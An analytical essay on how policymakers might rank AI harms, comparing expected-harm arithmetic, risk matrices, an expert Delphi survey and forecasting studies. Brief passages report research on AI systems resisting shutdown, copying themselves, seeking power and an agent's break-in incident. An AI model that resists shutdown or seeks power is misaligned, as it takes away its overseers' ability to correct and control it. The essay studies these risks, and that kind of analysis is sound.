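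NIST's guidance has a similar exception to its general advice to rank by risk level. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", it says development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risk. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about engineered plagues could each cite this passage to demand a halt, but it doesn't tell an agency which demand to answer first.

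### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Many donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where money and effort do most good, rank problems by their scale, their tractability and their neglectedness (how little effort already goes into them). One common version multiplies the three:

harm prevented per extra dollar = (harm prevented per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar).

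The intermediate units cancel, leaving the harm that an extra dollar would prevent. The last factor represents neglectedness, because an extra million dollars is a larger percentage increase for a small budget than for a large one.

To extend the invented example, suppose society spends 100 million dollars a year on preventing fraud, 50 million on job loss and 20 million on catastrophe, and that doubling those budgets would remove 40%, 5% and 10% of the expected harm respectively. Each extra million would prevent 0.36 units of expected harm from fraud, 0.12 from job loss and 0.5 from catastrophe. Catastrophe would rank first, and job loss, which had the highest expected harm, would rank last. But if doubling the catastrophe budget removed only 5% of the harm, its figure would drop to 0.25 and fraud would rank first. The percentage for catastrophe is also a guess, because nobody can observe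 a fall in the probability of something that has never happened.

Neglect is also ambiguous evidence. A problem may attract little money because people have overlooked it, or because they looked and found nothing useful to do. The criterion suits donors better than governments. A foundation can decide that fraud already gets plenty of attention and leave it to the police, but a government is responsible for the police too.

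Even so, governments do consider what a remedy would achieve. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as leaving its lowest tier of systems without mandatory requirements because the burden of regulation would outweigh the benefit. Those systems may still do some harm, but they rank low partly because regulating them would achieve too little to justify the burden.

### Reversibility

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, treats reversibility as a criterion of its own. Its voluntary guidance for assessing AI systems, *HUDERIA*, uses it alongside scale, scope and probability. A wrongly refused benefit and a wrongful deportation might affect the same number of people with the same probability, but the refusal is easier to reverse because an official can pay the benefit later with interest.

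There are two reasons to give irreversible harms extra weight. The first is that they last longer, which a careful measure of severity should already include. The second is that a planner who underestimates an irreversible harm can't correct the mistake when better evidence arrives, as she could with a reversible one. This second reason would apply even if both harms looked equally large today.

In the invented example, suppose later help could repair half the damage from fraud and job loss but none of the damage from catastrophe. The lasting expected harm would then be 45 for fraud, 60 for job loss and 100 for catastrophe. Catastrophe would rank first even though its probability had not changed.

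People can disagree about how much of a harm can be repaired. A bank can refund a stolen pension, but many victims never get their money back, and a worker who finds a new job after three years has still lost those years. Treating everything short of extinction as reversible would move nearly all present harms to the bottom of the ranking, including many that are permanent for the people who suffer them. A planner also has to avoid counting permanence twice, once as part of severity and again as a separate criterion.

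### Who bears the harm

Two harms with the same total can fall on very different people. A planner can allow for this by giving some people's losses more weight. If the victims of fraud in the invented example are mostly poor pensioners and she counts their losses double, fraud's expected harm rises from 90 to 180 and fraud ranks first. A modest weight can therefore be enough to change the order, though the moral reasons for choosing it are separate from the arithmetic.

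Vei, Giudici and colleagues built a ranking on this idea in *AI Harmonics* (2025). Their index is meant to show how concentrated each type of harm is at the severe end of a scale. They used 816 annotations in which experts had recorded the type of harm and the group affected in incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI controversies. The user of the index arranges nine groups from least to most severe. The published illustration uses this order: artists, data subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public.

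The index then takes each type of harm, works out what share of its annotations concerns each group, and produces a score between 0 and 1. With nine groups, the published formula reduces to

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / 9.

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, because most of it fell on groups near the top of the list. Physical harm scored 0.73. Financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51, close to the score for harm spread evenly across all nine groups.

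The index needs no probabilities or prices, so it can be used where data are poor. But because the formula uses shares, a type of harm with ten incidents can outrank one with ten thousand. It also counts a death and a bruise the same if they happen to members of the same group. The index measures whom AI harms, after the user has decided whose harm matters most.

Vei and colleagues tested how much that decision affects the result. When they swapped neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, the ranking of harms barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97, so slight disagreements about the order matter little. Across every possible order of the groups, however, the score for political harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Reversing the published order changes each score to 1 minus its old value, which would move political harm from first place to last and financial harm from last to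 first. Such large changes are a realistic test because people who disagree about AI often disagree about whose losses should count for more.

### The urgency and consequence grid

In its November 2026 report, the World Internet Conference instead uses its criteria to choose a kind of response. It combines urgency with potential consequences, its term for severity, in a grid of four typical situations.

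| Situation | Response | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with fairly local effects | Rapid response | Reporting, coordination between platforms, warnings and remedies for victims |
| Less urgent, with effects that could spread widely as they build up | Long-term monitoring | Tracking effects by occupation and population group, then adjusting training, job support or teaching |
| Urgent, with wide effects that are hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on use, delayed release, and ways for people to take over or undo what a system does |
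| Less urgent, local and easy to correct | Routine management | Quality checks, human review, user feedback and periodic reassessment |

Cloned-voice fraud is suited to rapid response. Each case does limited harm, but the next one may be hours away, so warning other banks and platforms the same day is more useful than a thorough study next year.

Slow harms need monitoring because good early results can hide them. The report cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in which an AI tutor that could give direct answers improved their performance in practice. After they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI.

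A system that could help someone design a pathogen needs safeguards before deployment, because even a fast response after release may be too late. The World Internet Conference applies this principle most strongly to work that could lead to superintelligence, and advises caution in both research and use until developers have established that they can control the result. An AI office assistant that occasionally misfiles a document needs only routine management. It should be reassessed if its use expands greatly, if it moves into a high-impact setting such as a hospital, or if similar errors start to cluster.

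The grid applies to situations rather than whole categories, so two kinds of cyberattack can fall in different cells. A situation can also move to another cell. For example, a dangerous ability that researchers have seen only in tests may spread to ordinary users, or better safeguards may turn an urgent problem into a routine one. The World Internet Conference therefore recommends regular review.

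Besides lacking numerical thresholds, the grid doesn't account for probability separately, so people can use it correctly and still rank the same harm differently. For a catastrophe that hasn't happened, urgency depends almost entirely on how much time people think is left. Kokotajlo, who expects fully automated AI research within a few years, would put loss of control among the urgent cases that need safeguards before deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect change over decades, could put it under long-term monitoring.

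The grid also does not rank the four responses against each other, so an agency with money for only one more team still has to choose between fraud warnings and pathogen tests. This matters less when different bodies do the work. Banks and platforms can handle rapid response while labour ministries track jobs and specialist institutes test models. For many harms, the grid removes the need for a single order of priority, which is probably its most useful contribution.

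### How coarse bands can reverse a ranking

The grid resembles a risk matrix, a table that sorts hazards into bands of frequency and severity and gives each cell a rating such as low, medium or high. Health services, engineers and terrorism analysts use risk matrices because they are quick and need no exact figures. In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes it rates a smaller risk above a larger one.

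The invented example shows how a matrix loses detail. If the matrix has two bands for probability, divided at 0.1, and two for size, divided at 1,000, all three harms get a medium rating, because fraud and job loss are probable but small and catastrophe is improbable but large. Raising the catastrophe's probability from 0.005 to 0.02 moved it from last place to first by expected harm, but its rating in the matrix stays medium.

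A reversed ranking is worse, because a planner who acts on it spends money in the wrong place. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain an example from Cox. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides low from high at 0.5. More severe hazards are always rarer, so that the two numbers add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has a risk of 0.065 (frequency times severity), and the matrix rates it medium because its frequency is high. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales has a risk of about 0.14, more than twice as much, but the matrix rates it low because neither number reaches 0.5. Under these conditions every medium hazard has a smaller risk than every low one, so a planner would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

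Cox calls matrices in such cases "worse than useless". The problem arises when severe harms are rarer than mild ones, which is common, partly because people work hardest to prevent the worst harms. The usual picture of AI also fits this pattern, with a great deal of fraud and no mass-casualty disaster.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood, using estimates from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, so the condition held. Risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. But the real infections rated medium carried more risk than those rated low, and the researchers found a reversal only after adding hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them, which seems about right for AI too.

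Some critics want to replace matrices altogether. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment with ranges and probability distributions. This would represent uncertainty better, but it wouldn't always produce a ranking. If the catastrophe in the invented example has a probability somewhere between 0.005 and 0.02, its expected harm is between 50 and 200. Fraud at 90 and job loss at 120 both lie inside that range, so the catastrophe could rank above both, between them or below both.

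### Putting deaths, rights and democracy on one scale

All the calculations so far assume that a planner can measure a stolen pension, a lost job and a million deaths in the same units. The usual unit is money, which works tolerably for property but much less well for free speech or a fair election. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission said it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least in money.

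Courts nevertheless put prices on rights when they award damages. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay 400 euros to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to another country. Multiplying that award by 100 million people would give 40 billion euros, but it isn't obvious that this total measures what a society loses when nobody in it has any privacy.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking the severity of harms without putting prices on them. A court ranks two interests when it decides, in a particular case, that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business. A long series of such decisions shows roughly how judges weigh these interests. Legislators made a similar ranking in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

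People can agree more easily on a ranking of harms than on a price for each, but ranks don't combine well with probabilities. Suppose the planner gives fraud a severity rank of 1, job loss 2 and catastrophe 3, then multiplies each by its probability. The results are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.03, so catastrophe barely counts. This is because the ranks make it only three times as bad as fraud, while the original figures made it 100 times as bad. Using severity bands with widely spaced values reduces this error, but someone then has to decide which harms share a band. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, puts more than a million deaths in the same top band as global democratic collapse.

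Other methods leave the harms in their own units. Multi-criteria analysis, for example, scores each option separately on criteria such as lives, rights and money, then applies weights, which are at least visible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that the usefulness of such techniques for frontier AI is largely untested, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure. It also warns that capability tests reveal little about risks to fundamental rights. A planner who relied on those tests might rank rights low simply because the tests don't detect violations.

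The usual argument for comparing such different harms is that even people who refuse to compare them rank them implicitly by where they put their effort. For example, an agency that assigns ten inspectors to hiring software and two to biological misuse has set a priority, even if it says that setting one is impossible.

Research effort is just as uneven. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 methods that computing researchers had proposed for measuring whether AI systems follow ethical principles. About 90% of the methods concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and fairness alone made up 46%. Roughly 10% covered the seven other principles, which include dignity, sustainability and avoiding harm.

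This does not show what the researchers, on reflection, think matters. Rismani and colleagues note that convenience, precedent and the available tools often determine what people measure, and a statistical test for unequal loan approvals is far easier to write than a test for lost dignity. Spending is ambiguous too, because an agency may spend more on preventing fraud only because fraud is cheaper to prevent. Some people also regard rights as limits that nobody may trade away, and they can support a budget for courts without believing that a fair trial is worth some number of lives. The reply therefore proves less than its supporters sometimes claim. It does show that people put effort into reducing some harms rather than others whether or not anyone has compared them, and that without a comparison, they will direct much of that effort out of habit and convenience.

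Politicians can also change a ranking by changing which harms are on the list. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which NIST is now revising. An agency that took its list of harms from the revised version could leave misinformation out of its ranking, however well it applied any of these criteria.

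## How experts rank the harms, and how far they agree

Any criterion for ranking harms requires estimates, but most harms of AI have no records to calculate them from, so planners ask experts. Most earlier surveys were about how dangerous AI is as a whole, which doesn't help anyone choose between harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks separately.

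### The Delphi study

The study used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and repeated rounds let them correct misunderstandings. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

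For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A substantial harm might kill between 1 and 99 people, a severe one up to a million, and a catastrophic one more than a million. A loss of over 100 billion dollars or a global collapse of democracy also counted as catastrophic. The levels are numbered from 1 to 5, so a split of 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points gives a mean severity of 3.45.

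The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no new measures aimed at AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
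|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

These categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks using AI, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or an AI with the wrong goals. Using AI to make a bioweapon would fit both. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result, so it is more a cause of harm than a harm.

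Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5% in either scenario.

The risks are not independent, since one disaster could count under several headings, so these figures can't simply be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability.

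### How little separates the leading harms

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and all five confidence intervals for catastrophe include 17.5%. A different sample of experts could easily have produced a different order.

False information scores almost as high as dangerous capabilities on mean severity, but its estimated chance of catastrophe is only about 60% as large. The means are close because the estimates for false information put more weight on the middle levels of the scale, and only two points separate a harm that kills 50 people from one that kills two million. Ranking by mean severity would therefore treat the two risks as equals, while ranking by the chance of catastrophe would put dangerous capabilities well ahead.

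The order changes again with mitigations. Competitive dynamics drops by about 10 percentage points to 7%, below environmental harm at 12%. This might mean that racing is easier to reduce than environmental damage, that experts expect some mitigations to happen anyway, or that a high estimate has further to fall. The study's design can't separate these explanations. The experts may also have had different policies in mind, because the scenario description was deliberately brief. Only 34 of them claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

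Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of experts. The top risk was chosen about twice as often as that, but almost three-quarters of the experts left it out of their top three.

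Overreliance on AI came eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that some risks outside an expert's field may be more salient, or that the severity scale misses part of what worries people. The second explanation seems plausible here, because the scale has columns for deaths, money, rights and privacy, but none for a gradual decline in people's ability to think for themselves. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" as people hand more decisions to AI.

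### What counts as a catastrophe

The experts' typical estimates were close together, mostly around "substantial" harm. They disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no past cases to calibrate against, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. On misalignment, one expert expected AI to handle software tasks by 2030 that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Another denied that AI has goals of its own.

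Some of the disagreement was about the scale itself. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion. That would count as catastrophic on the scale even if society as a whole were flourishing. Others wrote that AI-assisted fraud had already passed the catastrophic threshold, which they put at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years. So some experts were adding up ordinary losses, while others were probably imagining a single disaster.

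This makes the headline result, a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 risks, less alarming than it sounds, because a catastrophe need not involve a million deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary, argues that most established risk frameworks would consider a 10% chance over five years "intolerable" and require action. One of the frameworks cited in the paper governs the safety of American dams, where the main concern is loss of life. The comparison works for engineered plagues but much less well for a year of unemployment among programmers.

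### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts agreed more about who is exposed to the risks and who should deal with them. They rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups, from AI developers to members of the public, on five-point scales. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if, among other conditions, at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases they considered extremely vulnerable but only 14% of those they considered moderately vulnerable.

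The experts thought AI users and other affected people were the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is useful to a planner because people who disagree about which harm to prioritize may still agree on who should act first.

According to Saeri and colleagues, the remaining disagreement about vulnerability is largely empirical, so better evidence could resolve it. Disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. Someone could know every technical detail of how AI agents interacting on a cloud company's servers caused harm and still be unsure whether the company should answer for it, because that depends on how far back along a chain of causes responsibility should reach. One expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife, whose maker we don't usually blame for a stabbing.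 Another compared regulators to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes they try.

This distinction is not entirely clear-cut. One expert argued that users are not really exposed to attacks on AI systems, even though they suffer the consequences, because attackers target developers and the companies that deploy the systems. That argument is about what "vulnerable" means, so counting victims more carefully would not settle it.

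### Limits of the panel

Experts assessed severity only in their own fields, so the ranking compares answers from different groups of 34 to 163 people. Experts may rate a danger higher than outsiders would because they have spent years studying it, or because they chose to study it when it already seemed serious. If this tendency is stronger in some fields than others, it could change the order, particularly since the leading scores are so close.

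The panel also did not represent the people a staged plan would affect. Of the panelists whose region was known, 79% were in Europe or North America, two people were in Africa, and three were in Latin America and the Caribbean. Nine panelists worked at frontier AI companies. Some participants nominated themselves, which may have attracted people who were already worried.

The examples at each level may also not be equally bad. The researchers acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. If so, the study understates power centralisation relative to risks whose worst outcomes are easier to count. After a pilot test, they also raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars, because some risks already cause more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. This left a gap in the scale where a loss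 of 50 billion dollars, for example, fits no level.

The most important omission for anyone planning a first stage is that Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations work. Planners can learn from their work which harms experts fear, but not whether a chip register or a fraud hotline would reduce those harms.

The answers are also a year old and predate the incidents of 2026, including the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. Those incidents might have made some experts more worried about misalignment and convinced others that ordinary security could contain it.

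### Forecasters and domain experts

Knowing a subject well is different from being good at estimating probabilities, so the Forecasting Research Institute has compared domain experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, drawn from both groups, estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, and tried to persuade one another.

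Domain experts in such exercises often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. One explanation, given in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), is that the experts are too pessimistic. People inclined to worry about catastrophes are more likely to make a career of studying them, and their work may not correct this pessimism. Superforecasters who are too optimistic, by contrast, find out when their predictions fail. The tournament participants most worried about AI also gave higher probabilities to a catastrophe that seemed unrelated to AI, which suggests that they are pessimistic in general.

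A weakness of that argument is that superforecasters get their feedback on questions that resolve soon, and nobody has received feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Someone can be very good at predicting next year's elections without any special insight into whether a new technology will kill everyone by 2100.

The institute has since checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than domain experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to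 what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

Despite this result in the experts' favor, the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. More importantly for ranking harms, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so a planner cannot use the forecasters' records to decide which camp to believe about catastrophe. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, which is too late to inform a first stage that has to start now.

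The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in the early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how quickly. A planner who asks them how long is left to prevent a harm will therefore get a wide range of answers.

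In the survey of May and June 2026, the usual pattern reversed for a smaller kind of disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that superforecasters gave a median probability of 70%, and experts 62%, that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public gave it 35%. Superforecasters and experts most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Their agreement suggests that protecting power grids and hospitals from attacks and faults would make sense to people who disagree about extinction.

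The same survey allows a rough check on the Delphi results. Its experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62% gives an overall chance of about 15%. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The comparison is inexact because the Delphi scale also included harms such as the loss of democracy, and because multiplying medians is only approximate. Still, the gap is another reason to suspect that many Delphi answers included accumulated losses, or that specialists gave high estimates for their own subjects.

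For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the probabilities are much lower and depend heavily on how quickly AI improves:

| Median expert estimate of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, with AI still an assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

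A planner who expects rapid progress should therefore give catastrophe about five times as much weight over the century as one who expects slow progress, even if both trust the same experts. The invented example of fraud, job loss and catastrophe showed that a much smaller change in probability can move a harm from last place to first. Faster progress would also increase present harms, though by less. The median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to grow from almost 21 billion dollars in 2025 to 46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow, and to 70 billion if it is rapid.

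### Whether discussion narrows the gap

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether experts and forecasters disagreed only because they had heard different arguments. If so, a long enough conversation should bring them together. The researchers used an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. It ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the tournament.

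One study compared the forecasts of 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI with those of 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a comparably drastic and lasting collapse. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, and neither group moved substantially towards the other. There were only 22 of them, selected because they disagreed, so this doesn't show that persuasion never works. But they were well informed, willing to spend time on the question and asked to take the other side seriously, which are better conditions than legislators and lobbyists usually have.

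The groups also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20, when averaged over the possible answers. A surprising answer could have a larger effect. Even so, a government that waited for the two sides to agree before adopting its first measures would probably wait well past 2030.

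The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would drive humanity extinct, greatly reduce its population or leave people reporting very low well-being. Most of the sceptics therefore thought AI could do serious harm, but they expected any disaster to take much longer, which would leave people more time to prevent it.

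## What people disagree about when they disagree about urgency

The concerned experts and the sceptics in the 2023 debate disagreed mostly about what will happen and when. But two officials who accept the same forecast can disagree about what to do first. One may think the state owes more to people it has already harmed, or worry that talk of extinction gives companies an excuse to ignore everything else.

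People who disagree about urgency may disagree about facts, morals or strategy. They may disagree about how likely a harm is, how soon it will come and how much a measure would reduce it, which are factual questions. The moral questions are whose harm counts and how much. The strategic question is how talking about one harm affects action on another. Strategic claims can also be tested, but the evidence has to come from newspapers, legislatures and budgets rather than from AI systems.

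A simple check is to ask two people to suppose they agree on every probability, date and effect. If they would then choose the same first measure, their disagreement was factual or strategic; otherwise, it is at least partly moral.

Researchers seldom discuss this dispute in their papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. AI ethics research mostly studies injustice and harms that people already suffer, while AI safety research mostly tries to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% were classed as disengaged. Only 59 papers looked for shared problems while also addressing the disagreements, and 32 mainly attacked the other side. A paper on a better fairness test could count as disengaged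 just by never mentioning AI safety, so the 95.4% doesn't measure hostility. But it does mean few papers examine what the two fields disagree about.

### Facts that evidence could settle

One factual dispute is whether advanced AI would tend to seek power. The usual argument is that staying switched on and controlling more resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, so very different systems might all resist human control. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of this argument and calls for a case strong enough to match governments' current interest in it. Experiments can help by testing whether models resist being shut down without being prompted to, but they can't settle the dispute because a more capable model may behave differently from the one tested.

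Events eventually settle disputes about timing, though perhaps too late to guide policy. By the early 2030s, either Kokotajlo's forecast or Narayanan and Kapoor's should look much worse than the other, but a government has to choose its first measures before then.

How much a measure would reduce a harm gets less attention than the harm's likelihood or timing, although it is often the easiest of the three to test. A bank could delay large transfers for a random half of its customers and compare the two groups' fraud losses a few months later. Nobody can run a similar trial on engineered pandemics. Testers can find out whether a model refuses to help design a pathogen, but not how many attacks its refusals prevent. An official who demands proof that a measure works will therefore nearly always start with present harms, even if she doesn't consider them morally more important.

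People who seem to disagree about a probability are sometimes thinking of different events. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people expect the danger to come from rogue AI rather than slow structural damage to society. Another said the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Either expert's probability of "AI catastrophe" would be hard to interpret unless the question specified which catastrophe.

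### Whose harm counts, and how much

No amount of data about AI would settle how a planner should weigh a person who has lost a benefit against a person who will be born in 2150. People can't measure such weights, but they can argue about them, test them against particular cases and vote on them.

The case for putting existing victims first is strongest when the government itself caused the harm. If a tax office's software wrongly accuses a family of fraud, the family has a claim on the office. The office can't refuse compensation on the grounds that the money would do more good in a biosecurity laboratory, just as a borrower can't refuse to repay a loan because a charity would make better use of the money. On this view, appeals, compensation and the withdrawal of faulty systems come first. The view is less helpful for deciding what comes next, because a duty to repair past harm doesn't determine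 which future harm to prevent.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further and says the foremost concern should be the kinds of massive, unnecessary suffering that existing and imminent technology is known to make possible. The argument is partly moral, but it also depends largely on the article's factual claim that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. A reader who thought extinction fairly likely could share the article's values and still reject its priorities.

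Another position gives priority to the worse off. Philosophers call it prioritarianism, and it holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. One way to write this is to add up the square roots of people's well-being:

total value = Σ √*w*,

where *w* is one person's well-being and the sum covers everyone. Raising someone from 1 to 4 adds one unit of value, but someone at 100 has to rise to 121 to add as much. Three units of well-being for the poorer person therefore count the same as 21 for the richer one. This supports early protection for benefit claimants, low-paid workers and people in poor countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint, that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk minimises future suffering while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in the global South.

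But giving priority to the worse off does not always mean addressing present harms first. An engineered pandemic would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce, and someone who dies at 20 has had far less life than most victims of fraud. A prioritarian who thought such a pandemic likely enough could put preventing it first for the sake of the poor.

Those who give equal weight to future people start from the idea that a death in 200 years is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. A planner who discounts future lives by 3% a year, simply because they are in the future, treats one death now as equal to about 370 deaths two centuries from now. It's hard to think of a justification that those 370 people would accept. If it doesn't matter when people are born, extinction is far worse than a disaster with survivors, because it also prevents every later life. If 100 billion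 people would otherwise live in the future, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 100,000 lives in expectation, which supports starting with limits on the most dangerous AI.

Critics reply that people who never exist are not deprived of anything, so failing to bring them into existence is nothing like killing them. This objection is serious, but it doesn't settle which measures should come first. Extinction would also kill about eight billion living people, and a 1% chance of that is 80 million expected deaths, so someone who gives no weight to merely possible people could still put preventing catastrophe first. Giving future people equal weight can also support early action on a present harm if the harm will last, as with a surveillance system that later governments would struggle to dismantle.

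The moral case for giving special weight to irreversible harms is partly that they take choices away from people in the future. People in 2080 may know more than people do now and want different things, so they might reject a permanent loss that seemed a reasonable trade-off at the time. On this view, testing open-weight models before release and guarding against pathogens and entrenched dictatorship should come before measures against losses that money can repair. Applied consistently, though, the same principle counts against some restrictions, because the death of a patient waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find is also permanent.

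Finally, many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast harm. Suppose someone claims that a measure has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10<sup>18</sup> future lives. In expectation it saves a million, so it beats a measure that is certain to save 100,000. If funders accepted such arguments, whoever described the biggest disaster would control the budget, and nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from one in a quadrillion. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a threshold, or cap the value of any outcome. People with this doubt tend to favour measures with visible results, and to put research before restrictions.

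How much the doubt applies to AI depends on whose estimate one uses. Even the sceptics' 0.12% in the 2023 debate is about one in 830, and people routinely insure against less likely events. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on whether someone counts it per day or per century.

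The doubt is more convincing when it is about the measure instead of the harm. Even if the chance of extinction is 1%, a particular reporting rule might lower it by only one in a billion, or not at all. Anyone who wants to put the rule first because of the stakes needs to explain how it would reduce that risk.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

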